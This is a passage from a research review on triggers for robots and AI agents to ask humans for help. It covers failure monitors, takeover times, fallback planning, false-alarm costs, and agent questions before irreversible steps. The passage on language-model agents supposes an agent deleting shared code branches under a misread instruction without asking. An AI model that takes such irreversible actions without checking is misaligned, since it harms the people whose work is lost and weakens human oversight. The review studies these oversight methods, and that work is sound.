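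Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, a system that learns from successful runs and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold that varies over the course of the task. They measure the average time from the start of a run to the alarm and compare it with the average length of a successful run. With the best scores, the alarm time was shorter. But this is a lenient standard. If a robot drops a hammer 10 seconds into a task that usually takes 30, an alarm at 12 seconds still meets it. In their illustrated examples, the alarm came when a part slipped from the gripper or when two arms dropped the hammer they were passing between them. Such an alarm is useful if a person can pick up the hammer, but it gives no warning before the failure.

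*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor, Sentinel, is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Sentinel monitors the robot's planned movements for erratic changes and uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

Calculating the score also takes time. Xu and colleagues tested an earlier method that samples 256 possible action sequences at every step, and it took 1.45 seconds per step. The vehicle in the braking example would travel 14.5 m in that time. FAIL-Detect's most reliable score took about 0.04 seconds.

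*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a monitor, FIPER, that has a different delay, meant to avoid false alarms. Robots can often cope with a brief disturbance, so FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the last few steps, and a moderately high score has to persist before it raises an alarm. This works better for a robot that gradually drifts off course than for one about to make a single fatal move.

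*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the alarm time as a share of the whole run. Many robots plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. ActProbe uses the differences between the overlapping parts, the size of the planned movements and a description of the task. After the first quarter of a run, it ranked failed runs as riskier than successful ones in 76 per cent of comparisons, averaged over nine test sets. The best earlier method reached 71 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

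So signs of failure often appear early in a run. But Huang and colleagues did not compare the timing of the alarms with the moment each run went wrong, and some runs may already have been impossible to save in the first quarter. They also tested ActProbe, without retraining it, on a real robot with a different body from the simulated one. ActProbe judged 11 of 24 trials correctly, more than the two competing monitors but no better than chance.

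For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through recorded runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. At the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, their monitor's average alarm came before the average marked moment. But some alarms can be late even when the average is early. If two runs both go wrong at step 60 and the alarms come at steps 20 and 90, the average alarm is at step 55, but the second alarm is 30 steps late.

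Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, avoid this problem by judging each run separately. They count a failure as detected by their monitor, VLA-TuG, only if the alarm comes no later than the marked failure. They suspected that a monitor trained on what happens after a failure learns to recognise runs that have already failed, so they removed everything after the failure from the training data. At equal false-alarm rates, VLA-TuG improved early detection by up to 30 per cent over the strongest learned alternative.

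Podolinsky and colleagues also choose the threshold to limit both the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm and the share of failed runs in which the alarm comes late or never. Earlier monitors typically limited only the first.

Even so, an alarm at the exact moment of failure counts as early. The marked failure is the moment when the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls badly enough to need help, which is also different from the point of no return. A robot that fumbles a grasp can often try again, and Ma and colleagues mark a recovery time in runs that went wrong and later succeeded. But a robot that loosens its grip on a glass may pass the point of no return before anything looks wrong. To find the actual lead time, researchers would have to hand over control later and later until the rescue stopped working. The saved robot states in *RESCUE* make this kind of test possible.

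### How long a person needs to take over

Research on driving does report warning times in seconds. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and asks the driver to take over when it reaches a situation it can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines takeover time as the time from this request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

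Liang and colleagues note that a long tail of drivers need much more time than the average. A car that allows every driver the average time will therefore leave some with too little.

A driver who has started to steer may not yet have the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react to the takeover request and another 3.89 seconds to regain control after pressing the takeover button. The slowest took 21.2 seconds between pressing the button and regaining control.

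The table below applies these delays to the braking example, assuming that the vehicle keeps its speed until the delay ends. Real systems may slow down while they wait for the driver.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest speed that allows a stop within 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 1 s, as in the example | 20 m | 8.2 m/s |
| 2.72 s, average takeover time | 37 m | 4.7 m/s |
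| 7.01 s, average time to regain control | 80 m | 2.1 m/s |

Some cars give far less warning than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations where the automation could not keep them in their lane. One requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver with the average takeover time would first touch the controls more than two seconds after the car left the lane.

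More warning generally helps, even though it makes drivers respond more slowly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes experiments by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven, so a quick reaction doesn't show that the warning was long enough.

But a warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes get worse again when drivers have much more time than they need, and they cite the risk that drivers will mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. This is a problem for anticipatory triggers. The alarm in cell 0 of the corridor gives the most lead time, but a person who looks up and sees an ordinary corridor may not respond.

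### When stopping is itself dangerous

If nobody can take over in time, the simplest fallback is to stop. This is usually fine for a robot arm above an empty table, but a car that stops in a fast traffic lane becomes an obstacle. With the same one-second delay and brakes as in the example, a car approaching from behind at 30 m/s needs 120 m to stop. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in mid-air, and it can hover only as long as its battery lasts. A surgical robot that stops after cutting a blood vessel but before closing it leaves the patient bleeding.

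In these cases, the alarm has to come while the agent can still reach a state where it is safe to wait. For the car, that might be the hard shoulder. The last moment to head for the hard shoulder can be much earlier than the last moment to brake.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, deal with this by restricting how the robot moves before any alarm. Their system, AESOP, has a reactive trigger, but its planner allows only movements that leave the robot a way to safety. The designers specify recovery regions where the robot must be able to stay once it arrives, such as a field where a drone can land or a zone where it can hover.

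The trigger uses a small language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which the system compares with those from earlier, uneventful operation. If even the closest matches are too different, the system raises an alarm. This check takes a fraction of a second. A larger language model then judges whether the anomaly matters, and either lets the robot continue or selects a recovery region. In a test with a real drone, the larger model treated another drone on the landing pad as a reason to land elsewhere, but not an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground.

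The larger model is slow, so the planner has to keep recovery regions reachable while the robot waits for a response. At every step, it calculates a route to the goal and a route to each of those regions. All the routes must start with the same action, so the robot can move towards its goal and still be on a route to safety. The recovery routes must also follow the same path for as long as the larger model may take to respond. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared path, usually slowing down, and takes the chosen branch when the response arrives.

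Sinha and colleagues tested their planner, AESOP, in 500 simulated drone scenarios, with a 4-second planning horizon and 1.5 seconds allowed for the larger model's answer. AESOP reached the selected recovery region every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of scenarios, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15 per cent. The comparison was designed to test the planner, so the improvement is evidence that AESOP prepares better, not that it detects danger earlier.

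The perfect score means that the drone reached the region the language model chose, which may have been the wrong one. In text-based tests with an air taxi, the best model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, called for a fallback in 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and dismissed the rest. The alarm can also miss anomalies. In simulated driving scenes, the small model used on the real drone detected 69 per cent of them, while a larger one detected 95 per cent. Newer models may well do better.

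Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find a recovery route at the start, the robot will always have at least one available, and that after an alarm it will reach the selected region within the planning horizon plus one step. The proof doesn't cover missed anomalies or bad choices by the language model. It also assumes that the planner predicts the robot's motion exactly and that the language model's answer arrives within the allotted time.

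That last assumption is hard to meet. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models from the drone's onboard computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. Both averages exceed the 1.5 seconds allowed in the simulation. The researchers leave open whether the system could choose a fallback by itself when the answer is late.

A person could replace the larger model. The planner would then have to keep the recovery routes together for as long as a slow person needs, perhaps 20 seconds instead of 3, and choose one itself if nobody responded.

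AESOP has a considerable advantage over a trigger based on a world model, especially in unfamiliar places, because it does not have to predict what unfamiliar thing will appear or whether the current plan will fail. It does have to predict how the robot will move and how long the decision will take, and its recovery regions must still be safe when the robot arrives. An engineer can measure some of this in advance, such as a vehicle's braking distance, without knowing what the vehicle will have to stop for.

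However, a planned fallback avoids only hazards the planner already represents, so the vehicle's route to the roadside could lead through the pit. To be safe, the vehicle must be able to complete its fallback on road it has already seen. With 15 m of visible road and a one-second delay, it must drive no faster than 8.2 m/s. It would then stop before the pit even without having predicted it.

A planner that always keeps a fallback can also rule out harmless routes. In the corridor, it would stop the agent at the one-way door even if only a storeroom lay beyond, because the agent could never get back to the familiar cells. A drone, by contrast, can leave its launch site for good because it has other places to land. If no known safe place lies beyond a one-way step, no planner can keep a fallback after taking it, so the agent has to ask for help before the step or not take it.

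## Which trigger raises fewer false alarms

An alarm that comes in time can still fail if the person who receives it has learned to ignore alarms. This can happen even with an accurate trigger, because irreversible errors are rare in most tasks and so most alarms can be false. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, 5 of which are dangerous. A trigger that catches all 5 but also fires on 1 per cent of the harmless steps raises about 100 false alarms, so about 20 of every 21 alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be true, the trigger would have to fire on only 0.05 per cent of the harmless steps.

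Twenty needless calls are a small price for a patient's life and a high one for a broken cup. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for software assistants that offer help unprompted, sets the threshold partly from the relative costs of false alarms and misses. The simplest rule of this kind is to ask when

probability of an error > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the robot should ask whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1 per cent. The average step in the example has a probability of 0.05 per cent, so the robot should ask only where the risk is at least twice the average. If a miss costs more than about 2,000 times as much and the robot can't tell one step from another, it should ask at every step, which means handing the whole job to a person.

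The 1 per cent in the example applies to steps, but many robot monitors limit the share of runs that contain a false alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* calibrates the thresholds of its monitor, FIPER, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs raises any alarm. If the 10,000 steps made up 100 runs of 100 steps, with the dangerous steps in 5 different runs, a limit of 5 per cent would allow false alarms in about 5 runs. A trigger that fired independently on 1 per cent of harmless steps would interrupt about 63 per cent of the harmless runs. In practice alarms tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but a rate per step and a rate per run are still not comparable.

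### Comparing triggers at equal numbers of alarms

A designer can lower any trigger's false-alarm rate by raising its threshold, but the trigger will then miss more dangers. Suppose trigger A catches 4 of the 5 dangerous steps with 200 alarms and trigger B catches 3 with 50. One way to compare them is to raise A's threshold until it also gives 50 alarms. If A still catches 4, it is the better trigger at that number of alarms, and if it catches only 2, B is better. Researchers can also fix the share of dangers caught and count the false alarms, as *PRISM* does in its tests.

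Success rates need the same care, because an agent that gets more help generally succeeds more often, even when the help comes at random moments. A fair test therefore includes a random trigger that fires as often as the triggers being compared.

To count false alarms, researchers also need to know what the agent would have done without help. In a simulator, they can run the same situation twice, once with help and once without. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot that explores unfamiliar places, starting from 40 randomly chosen states. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with guidance, but a count of the states where guidance made no difference would be a better measure of false alarms.

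### Predicting when an expert would step in

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to avoid needless requests for help by predicting when an expert would intervene. They argue that the agent's uncertainty is a poor predictor of this and give two examples from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to take over, but the agent's uncertainty stayed below the threshold for requesting help. In the other, the agent was handling a curve correctly, but its uncertainty was high enough to trigger a request.

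The AIM system trains a network to give each action in each state a score, Q. In states where the expert has acted, the target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the action the agent would now take, if the two differ by more than a set tolerance. As the agent learns to act like the expert, fewer of its actions have a target of +1 and its scores fall.

These targets cover only states in which the expert has acted. A temporal-difference term carries the scores to earlier states by pulling each score towards

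γ × max over actions of Q(next state, action)

In the driving tests, γ was 0.99. If the score at a mistake is 1, the target ten steps earlier is about 0.90, so a request for help can come before the mistake. But the target uses the maximum score over all actions in the next state, including ones the agent would never choose. A score can therefore be high just because a mistake is possible, which could cause false alarms.

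The agent calls the expert when its current state's score exceeds the 95th percentile of its past states' scores, recalculated with its current policy. The expert then keeps control until the agent's proposed action is close enough to the expert's. About 5 per cent of past states score above this threshold however good the agent is, unless many scores are tied. Requests can therefore stop only if the agent no longer reaches states like those, although Cai and colleagues say that requests decrease automatically as the agent improves.

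### What AIM's results show

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles, and in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the agent had to open a series of doors. They allowed at most 2,000 steps that involved the expert, then measured how often the trained policy succeeded alone. In MetaDrive, they used 50 maps for training and 50 others for testing. They compared AIM with ThriftyDAgger, which has a novelty gate and a risk critic; EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when copies of the policy disagree; and PVP, in which the expert watches constantly and decides when to step in.

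| Method | Expert steps in MetaDrive | Success in MetaDrive | Expert steps in MiniGrid | Success in MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1,900 (24%) | 82% | 400 (9%) | 63% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 (21%) | 58% | 2,000 (27%) | 42% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 (55%) | 60% | 2,000 (36%) | 38% |
| PVP | 400 (19%) | 62% | 200 (12%) | 34% |

The percentages in brackets are shares of all training steps. The PVP expert took control for a few hundred steps but had to watch all 2,000. The AIM policy nearly matched the expert in MetaDrive, where the expert succeeded in 84 per cent of runs. In MiniGrid, the expert succeeded in 78 per cent.

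Without the temporal-difference term, AIM's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 82 to 57 per cent, about the same as ThriftyDAgger's. This is the best evidence in the study for looking ahead. But the term also gives scores to states where the expert never acted, so the drop may come partly from poorer coverage of those states. Cai and colleagues don't report how much the 57 per cent varied between training runs.

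A trained policy's success is also an indirect measure of how accurate its alarms are, because the agent can learn from a false alarm and may learn nothing new from a true one. Cai and colleagues did not count how often the agent made a mistake without asking for help, or asked when it would have coped alone. In MetaDrive, the AIM agent learned more than the ThriftyDAgger agent from about the same amount of help. The expert took 24 per cent of the AIM agent's training steps and 21 per cent of ThriftyDAgger's. The AIM agent needed much less help only in MiniGrid.

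Cai and colleagues come closest to showing false alarms in a test on a straight road with some traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, the AIM agent asked for help only near the cones and the roadblock, while the ThriftyDAgger agent asked along most of the road. After 4,000 steps, the AIM agent had stopped asking, but the ThriftyDAgger agent still asked near the obstacles. However, this is only one artificial road, and the requests were false alarms only if the agent could have driven safely without help.

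The comparison doesn't separate present from future uncertainty either, because ThriftyDAgger already contains a risk critic. EnsembleDAgger has none and did about as well in both environments. AIM differs in that its score predicts disagreement with the expert. Hoque and colleagues' objection to LazyDAgger could also be made against AIM, because any difference above the tolerance counts fully, even in open space.

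The experts were neural networks, and AIM's targets use the same rule that these networks used to decide when to intervene in the first two training runs, so AIM had to predict a rule that its designers already knew. A person might step in late, or because of something the rule doesn't cover. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no human study and assumed an expert who acts correctly.

### No single rule wins

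In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 MiniGrid tasks, 11 simple video games (including CoinRun) and 5 simulated robot-arm tasks. The agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced different ones, where it could hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later.

The agent had no access to this expert during training, so the researchers simulated the test by letting a weaker version of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help on the training tasks. For the real test, they used the request threshold that had worked best in this simulation.

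Their score subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for every step the expert takes, and combines the results for several penalty sizes. At the largest penalty, an agent that leaves every step to the expert ends up with roughly zero reward. Although the score penalizes help, the agents could still ask for different amounts of it.

No method scored best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned in the imitation test, did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. In the base-rate example, though, a random trigger that raised 100 alarms would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching any particular dangerous step. Danesh and colleagues measure reward over whole tasks, in which help is often useful at many moments.

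They also compared confidence in the next action with Deep SVDD, a method that flags unfamiliar inputs. The confidence measures did significantly better in 10 of the 19 environments. The earlier CoinRun study, by some of the same researchers, had suggested the opposite. Deep SVDD ran with default settings, which may have hurt its performance. In the appendix, the agent asks for help when its anomaly score is below the threshold, which is the reverse of the main text. This may be an error in the description, but if the code did the same, the comparison is not evidence about how well novelty scores work.

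To see how much better a request policy could be, the researchers trained one directly on the test tasks with the expert present. Policies trained this way gave substantially better results in 10 environments, so there were better moments to ask that simple thresholds missed. Such a policy receives only present information, but it has learned from what followed earlier requests, much like a risk critic. None of the methods a designer could normally use included a risk critic or a world model, so the study mostly compares reactive triggers with one another.

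### How much success each request buys

Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, use a different measure, the increase in success divided by the share of steps in which the robot had help. Their robot had to reach a given point in a simulated building. A small network decided whether to ask for help based on the robot's current view and the direction of the goal. Training rewarded reaching the goal and penalised asking for help.

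| Penalty for asking | Steps with help | Success | Increase in success per unit of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0% | 52% | – |
| High | 13% | 62% | 0.79 |
| Moderate | 30% | 91% | 1.28 |
| None | 71% | 96% | 0.61 |

The moderate penalty is best by this ratio, but the ratio doesn't show how quickly the benefit of extra help shrinks. Increasing help from 13 to 30 per cent raised success by 28 points, while increasing it from 30 to 71 per cent added only 5 more. Those last 5 points might still be worth the extra help if errors are irreversible.

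The study didn't compare its trigger with a random one, or with any other method, that asked for help equally often, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking at the right time. The expert was a program that followed the shortest path. In another test, one real person helped the robot for 23 per cent of its steps in an unfamiliar simulated building, and it succeeded in 13 of 14 runs. Without help, it had succeeded in one of the 14.

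Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, do compare rules at nearly equal numbers of requests. Their agent is a small language model that finds and moves objects in a simulated house, where instructions can be vague and people may move things. When it asks for help, a stronger model chooses its next action. One rule asks when the estimated chance of eventual success falls below a threshold. The rule that Min and colleagues propose also takes into account how help would change what happens next, and asks only if

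extra chance of success > r × extra requests

where r is the cost of a request. They first recorded what happened with and without help at random moments, then adjusted r until the expected number of requests fitted the budget.

On the harder tasks, with about one request per task, the agent succeeded in 25 of 40 tasks with their rule, 19 with random requests and 17 with the simple threshold. It succeeded in 12 without help and 27 with help at every step. The simple threshold did badly because help raised the chance of success only briefly. Once the weaker model took over, it soon got into trouble and asked again, so it used its requests in situations where single steps of help did not rescue it.

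With only forty tasks, some of the gap could be due to chance. The simple threshold was already forward-looking, since it was based on the probability of eventual success, but it didn't account for what a request would achieve.

### Present against future uncertainty

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared present and future uncertainty as triggers at an equal number of alarms. Researchers could do this by using the same agent and novelty score for both triggers, scoring the current state for one and the states a world model predicts for the other. They would set the thresholds so that both triggers raised the same number of alarms, then count the irreversible errors each caught before the point of no return.

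*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to comparing the two triggers directly. Its detector uses a world model to predict compressed versions of the camera images that will follow the robot's next planned movements. A second network uses the predictions so far to estimate whether the run will fail. The researchers compared this detector with several existing ones, including novelty detectors, and calibrated the thresholds on the same successful runs. On simulated household tasks that averaged more than 8,500 steps, Foresight reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative.

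The gap was much smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Foresight ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one in 76 per cent of comparisons, and the best alternative did so in 72 per cent. For balanced accuracy, each method used the calibration setting that suited it best, so some methods could have raised more alarms than others. Foresight also learned from failed runs, unlike the novelty detectors. The ranking uses the highest score at any time in a run, so a warning at the very end counts as much as an early one.

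A version of Foresight that judged each moment separately had the same predictions but did little better than chance on real robots. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tracking how the run has developed.

### Where the needless alarms come from

A novelty score typically raises a false alarm when the agent meets a new situation it can handle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* explains that triggers based on disagreement between proposed actions can raise one when a robot has several good options. Suppose ten sampled actions steer a robot round an obstacle, five of them 30° to the left and five 30° to the right, giving a standard deviation of 30°. Ten actions spread evenly between 47° left and 47° right have the same standard deviation, although they show no clear plan.

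FIPER therefore uses entropy, which depends on how many groups the actions fall into. With groups 10° wide, the entropy is 0.69 for the two clear options and 2.30 for the even spread. A threshold between these values would avoid an alarm at the obstacle.

Two routes may start almost identically and separate slowly, so *REALM* (2025), which estimates how useful different kinds of human help would be, samples a robot's actions over several future steps. Looking ahead could give a person time to choose the route. But if both routes are fine, a request for help is still a false alarm, and looking ahead only makes it come earlier.

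An anticipatory trigger also depends on the accuracy of its world model. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how well such models reproduce the failures of robot policies. On one set of tasks, the models' predicted rates for particular types of failure were off by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. If a failure occurs in 5 of 100 runs and a model overestimates its rate by 16 points, the model predicts 21 failures, at least 16 of which are false alarms. An underestimate would cause missed failures instead. These errors come from simulating whole tasks, so a trigger that looks only a few steps ahead may do better.

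*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* warns that combining triggers can increase false alarms. Suppose two triggers each fire on 1 per cent of harmless steps in the base-rate example. If either can raise the alarm, there are between 100 and 200 false alarms, depending on how often the triggers fire together. Requiring both to fire, as FIPER does, gives at most 100 false alarms but leads to more misses.

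### What alarms cost people

Jiang and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks with 20 participants, who supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area and also had to check objects it had detected. Each person worked for ten minutes without alerts, ten with a simple rule and ten with a learned trigger. The simple rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned trigger, developed from simulated missions, was designed to raise one when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

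| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 8 useful and 9 unsuccessful alerts per session for the simple rule, and 7 useful and 4 unsuccessful for the learned trigger. The learned trigger therefore gave about five fewer unsuccessful alerts and about one fewer useful alert. An unsuccessful alert isn't always a false alarm, since the person may have ignored it or given poor guidance.

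Even with the simple rule, participants had a lower workload than with no alerts, and they said alerts saved them from having to watch the robot continuously. Alarms therefore burden people who could otherwise ignore the robot, but help those who would otherwise have to supervise it constantly. The robot in this study could usually wait for help, so the results don't show how people respond when a late answer means an irreversible error.

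Interruptions also require context switching, the effort of leaving one task for another and then returning. Cai and colleagues count expert steps, which leaves out this effort. Twenty interventions of 20 steps and 400 interventions of one step both use 400 expert steps, but the latter interrupt the person 20 times as often. In the ThriftyDAgger user study, people with fewer interruptions found more pairs in their card game, which is indirect evidence that switching takes effort. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues measured how long people take to return to their earlier task.

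An agent can interrupt less often by asking for more at once. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often language-model agents may question a user. In an online shopping task, agents allowed one question kept 93 per cent of the benefit of unlimited asking, because one message could cover several requirements. In the other kinds of task tested the same way, they kept 20 to 35 per cent with one question and 65 to 76 per cent with three. An agent that looks ahead could in principle combine questions about several later steps, whereas a purely reactive agent asks only as each difficulty arises.

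The evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust is mixed. *TanCRAFT* (2026), which concerns warnings to people assembling parts, cites research showing that false alarms can make people less likely to act on automated warnings and to rely on them. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their three conditions. Average trust was slightly higher for the simple rule, perhaps because it fired when the robot had visibly stopped, which people could understand. Ten minutes may also be too short for trust to decline.

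If false alarms do reduce trust, they also lead to misses. In the base-rate example, a person who ignores one alarm in five, whether true or false, lets through one of the five dangerous steps on average, even though the trigger detected all five.

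## Language-model agents and steps that cannot be undone

An agent built on a language model plans in text and acts by calling software tools, for example to edit a file, query a database or send an email. Unlike the vehicle in the braking example, it can usually pause between calls and wait for an answer without anything getting worse, so a lead time of zero is often enough. Deciding which of its many calls to ask about is harder than deciding how early to ask.

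Suppose a programmer tells such an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it may exist both on the programmer's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent plans to list the branches on the server, pick those nobody has changed for six months, and delete them. The example is adapted from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how the AI developer Anthropic checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code.

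An agent following a next-step rule asks for help when it is unsure what to do next. If the confidence threshold is 90 per cent and the agent is 97 per cent confident in each of its three steps, it never asks.

Under an accumulated-uncertainty rule, the agent asks for help when its combined uncertainty about the steps exceeds a limit. If it is 97 per cent confident in each of three steps and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9 per cent. With a limit of 20 per cent, the agent again doesn't ask. In a ten-step plan, the same confidence in each step would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one error, and the agent would ask even though no single step looked doubtful.

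An action-based rule requires the agent to ask before any action classed as irreversible, such as deleting data or sending a payment, however confident it is. Under this rule the agent would stop before the deletion, but it would also stop if the programmer had listed every branch to delete by name.

If the programmer meant only the branches on their own computer, both confidence-based rules miss the error. Each 97 per cent figure holds only if the same reading of the instruction is right, so combining the figures doesn't account for the chance that this reading is wrong.

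The next-step rule is reactive, while the accumulated-uncertainty rule is anticipatory if it includes steps the agent has not yet taken. The action-based rule does not measure unfamiliarity or the risk of a particular plan. It relies on the foresight of whoever wrote the list of irreversible actions.

### KnowNo and the next step

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early next-step rule called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The system then asks the model which option is correct and uses its probabilities for the letters A to E as confidence scores.

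KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the person to choose. With a cut-off of 0.2, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl scored 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, but not if they scored 0.90 and 0.06.

Ren and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal calibration on 400 labelled scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest score the model gave to any correct step in the task. This extends the guarantee to the whole task, but the robot still decides whether to ask based only on its current options.

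In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences but knew only some of them. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and the arm succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent without help. It asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

The guarantee does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, but KnowNo still reached its target by asking for help more often. In the kitchen scenarios, it asked 86 per cent of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 67 per cent with PaLM 2, the researchers' main model.

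But the guarantee holds only on average, across scenarios like those used for calibration. A target of 75 per cent allows a quarter of tasks to fail, and those failures can include every case where the model is confidently wrong. The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly, the text to describe the objects correctly and the robot to be able to carry out the chosen step.

### Adding up doubt over a run

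Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, score a whole run instead of its latest step. At each step, the agent writes a thought and an action, then receives an observation, such as a search result. The step's uncertainty, U, depends on how improbable the agent's words were according to the language model. Its weight, W, depends on how far the run has strayed from the question and how poorly the observation fits the action. The total is

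U(agent) = √( average of (W × U)² over all steps )

Zhao and colleagues set the weights by training a small statistical model on hand-labelled runs. The model estimates whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course.

The tests of SAUP used agents that answered questions with the help of Wikipedia or Google. Each method's score was how often it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, and guessing would score 50 per cent. On true-or-false questions that required several unstated inferences, with the small model Llama 3 8B, SAUP scored 79 per cent and the best single-step measure scored 60 per cent. On another set of questions, with the stronger GPT-4o, SAUP scored 78 per cent and the best single-step measure 77 per cent.

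The weights produced nearly all of the gain in the test where it was largest. Without them, the same formula reached only 58 per cent. In other tests, the unweighted formula beat the best single-step measure by up to 7 points, so adding up uncertainty across steps helped in some cases. But the weights are a learned estimate of whether a run is going wrong, so SAUP is partly a predictor of failure.

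Because the formula takes an average, routine steps can hide a dangerous one. Suppose all the weights are 1. A step with an uncertainty of 1.0 that follows a single step at 0.1 gives a total of 0.71. After nine such steps, the total is only 0.33. An agent could therefore read a series of files with little uncertainty, reach a deletion it is very uncertain about, and still be below a threshold of 0.5. A sum would avoid this problem but would penalise long tasks, as it did on the gravel path.

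SAUP also scores steps the agent has already taken. To use it as a trigger before the agent acts, a designer would have to make the agent write out its plan and score the planned steps without the observations they would produce. Zhao and colleagues did not test this or use SAUP to decide when to ask for help.

### When an answer is still useful

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. They removed one piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions it normally needed. They tested four models on 84 incomplete versions of tasks, in more than 6,000 runs. For three of the test conditions, the table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

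| Missing information | Nothing missing | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input data, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a lot only near the start. In code repair, learning it still helped near the end, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that getting an answer after the midpoint is worse than getting none, but this was true only in some conditions. Each row covers fewer than 30 combinations of model and task, so some differences may be due to chance.

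The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office-work sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These agents mostly risked wasted work, but if an agent has already sent a payment, an answer comes too late to stop it.

### Missed and needless questions

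In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The gaps were missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The agents could ask questions, and a second language model answered those that addressed one of the gaps. Any other question counted as needless.

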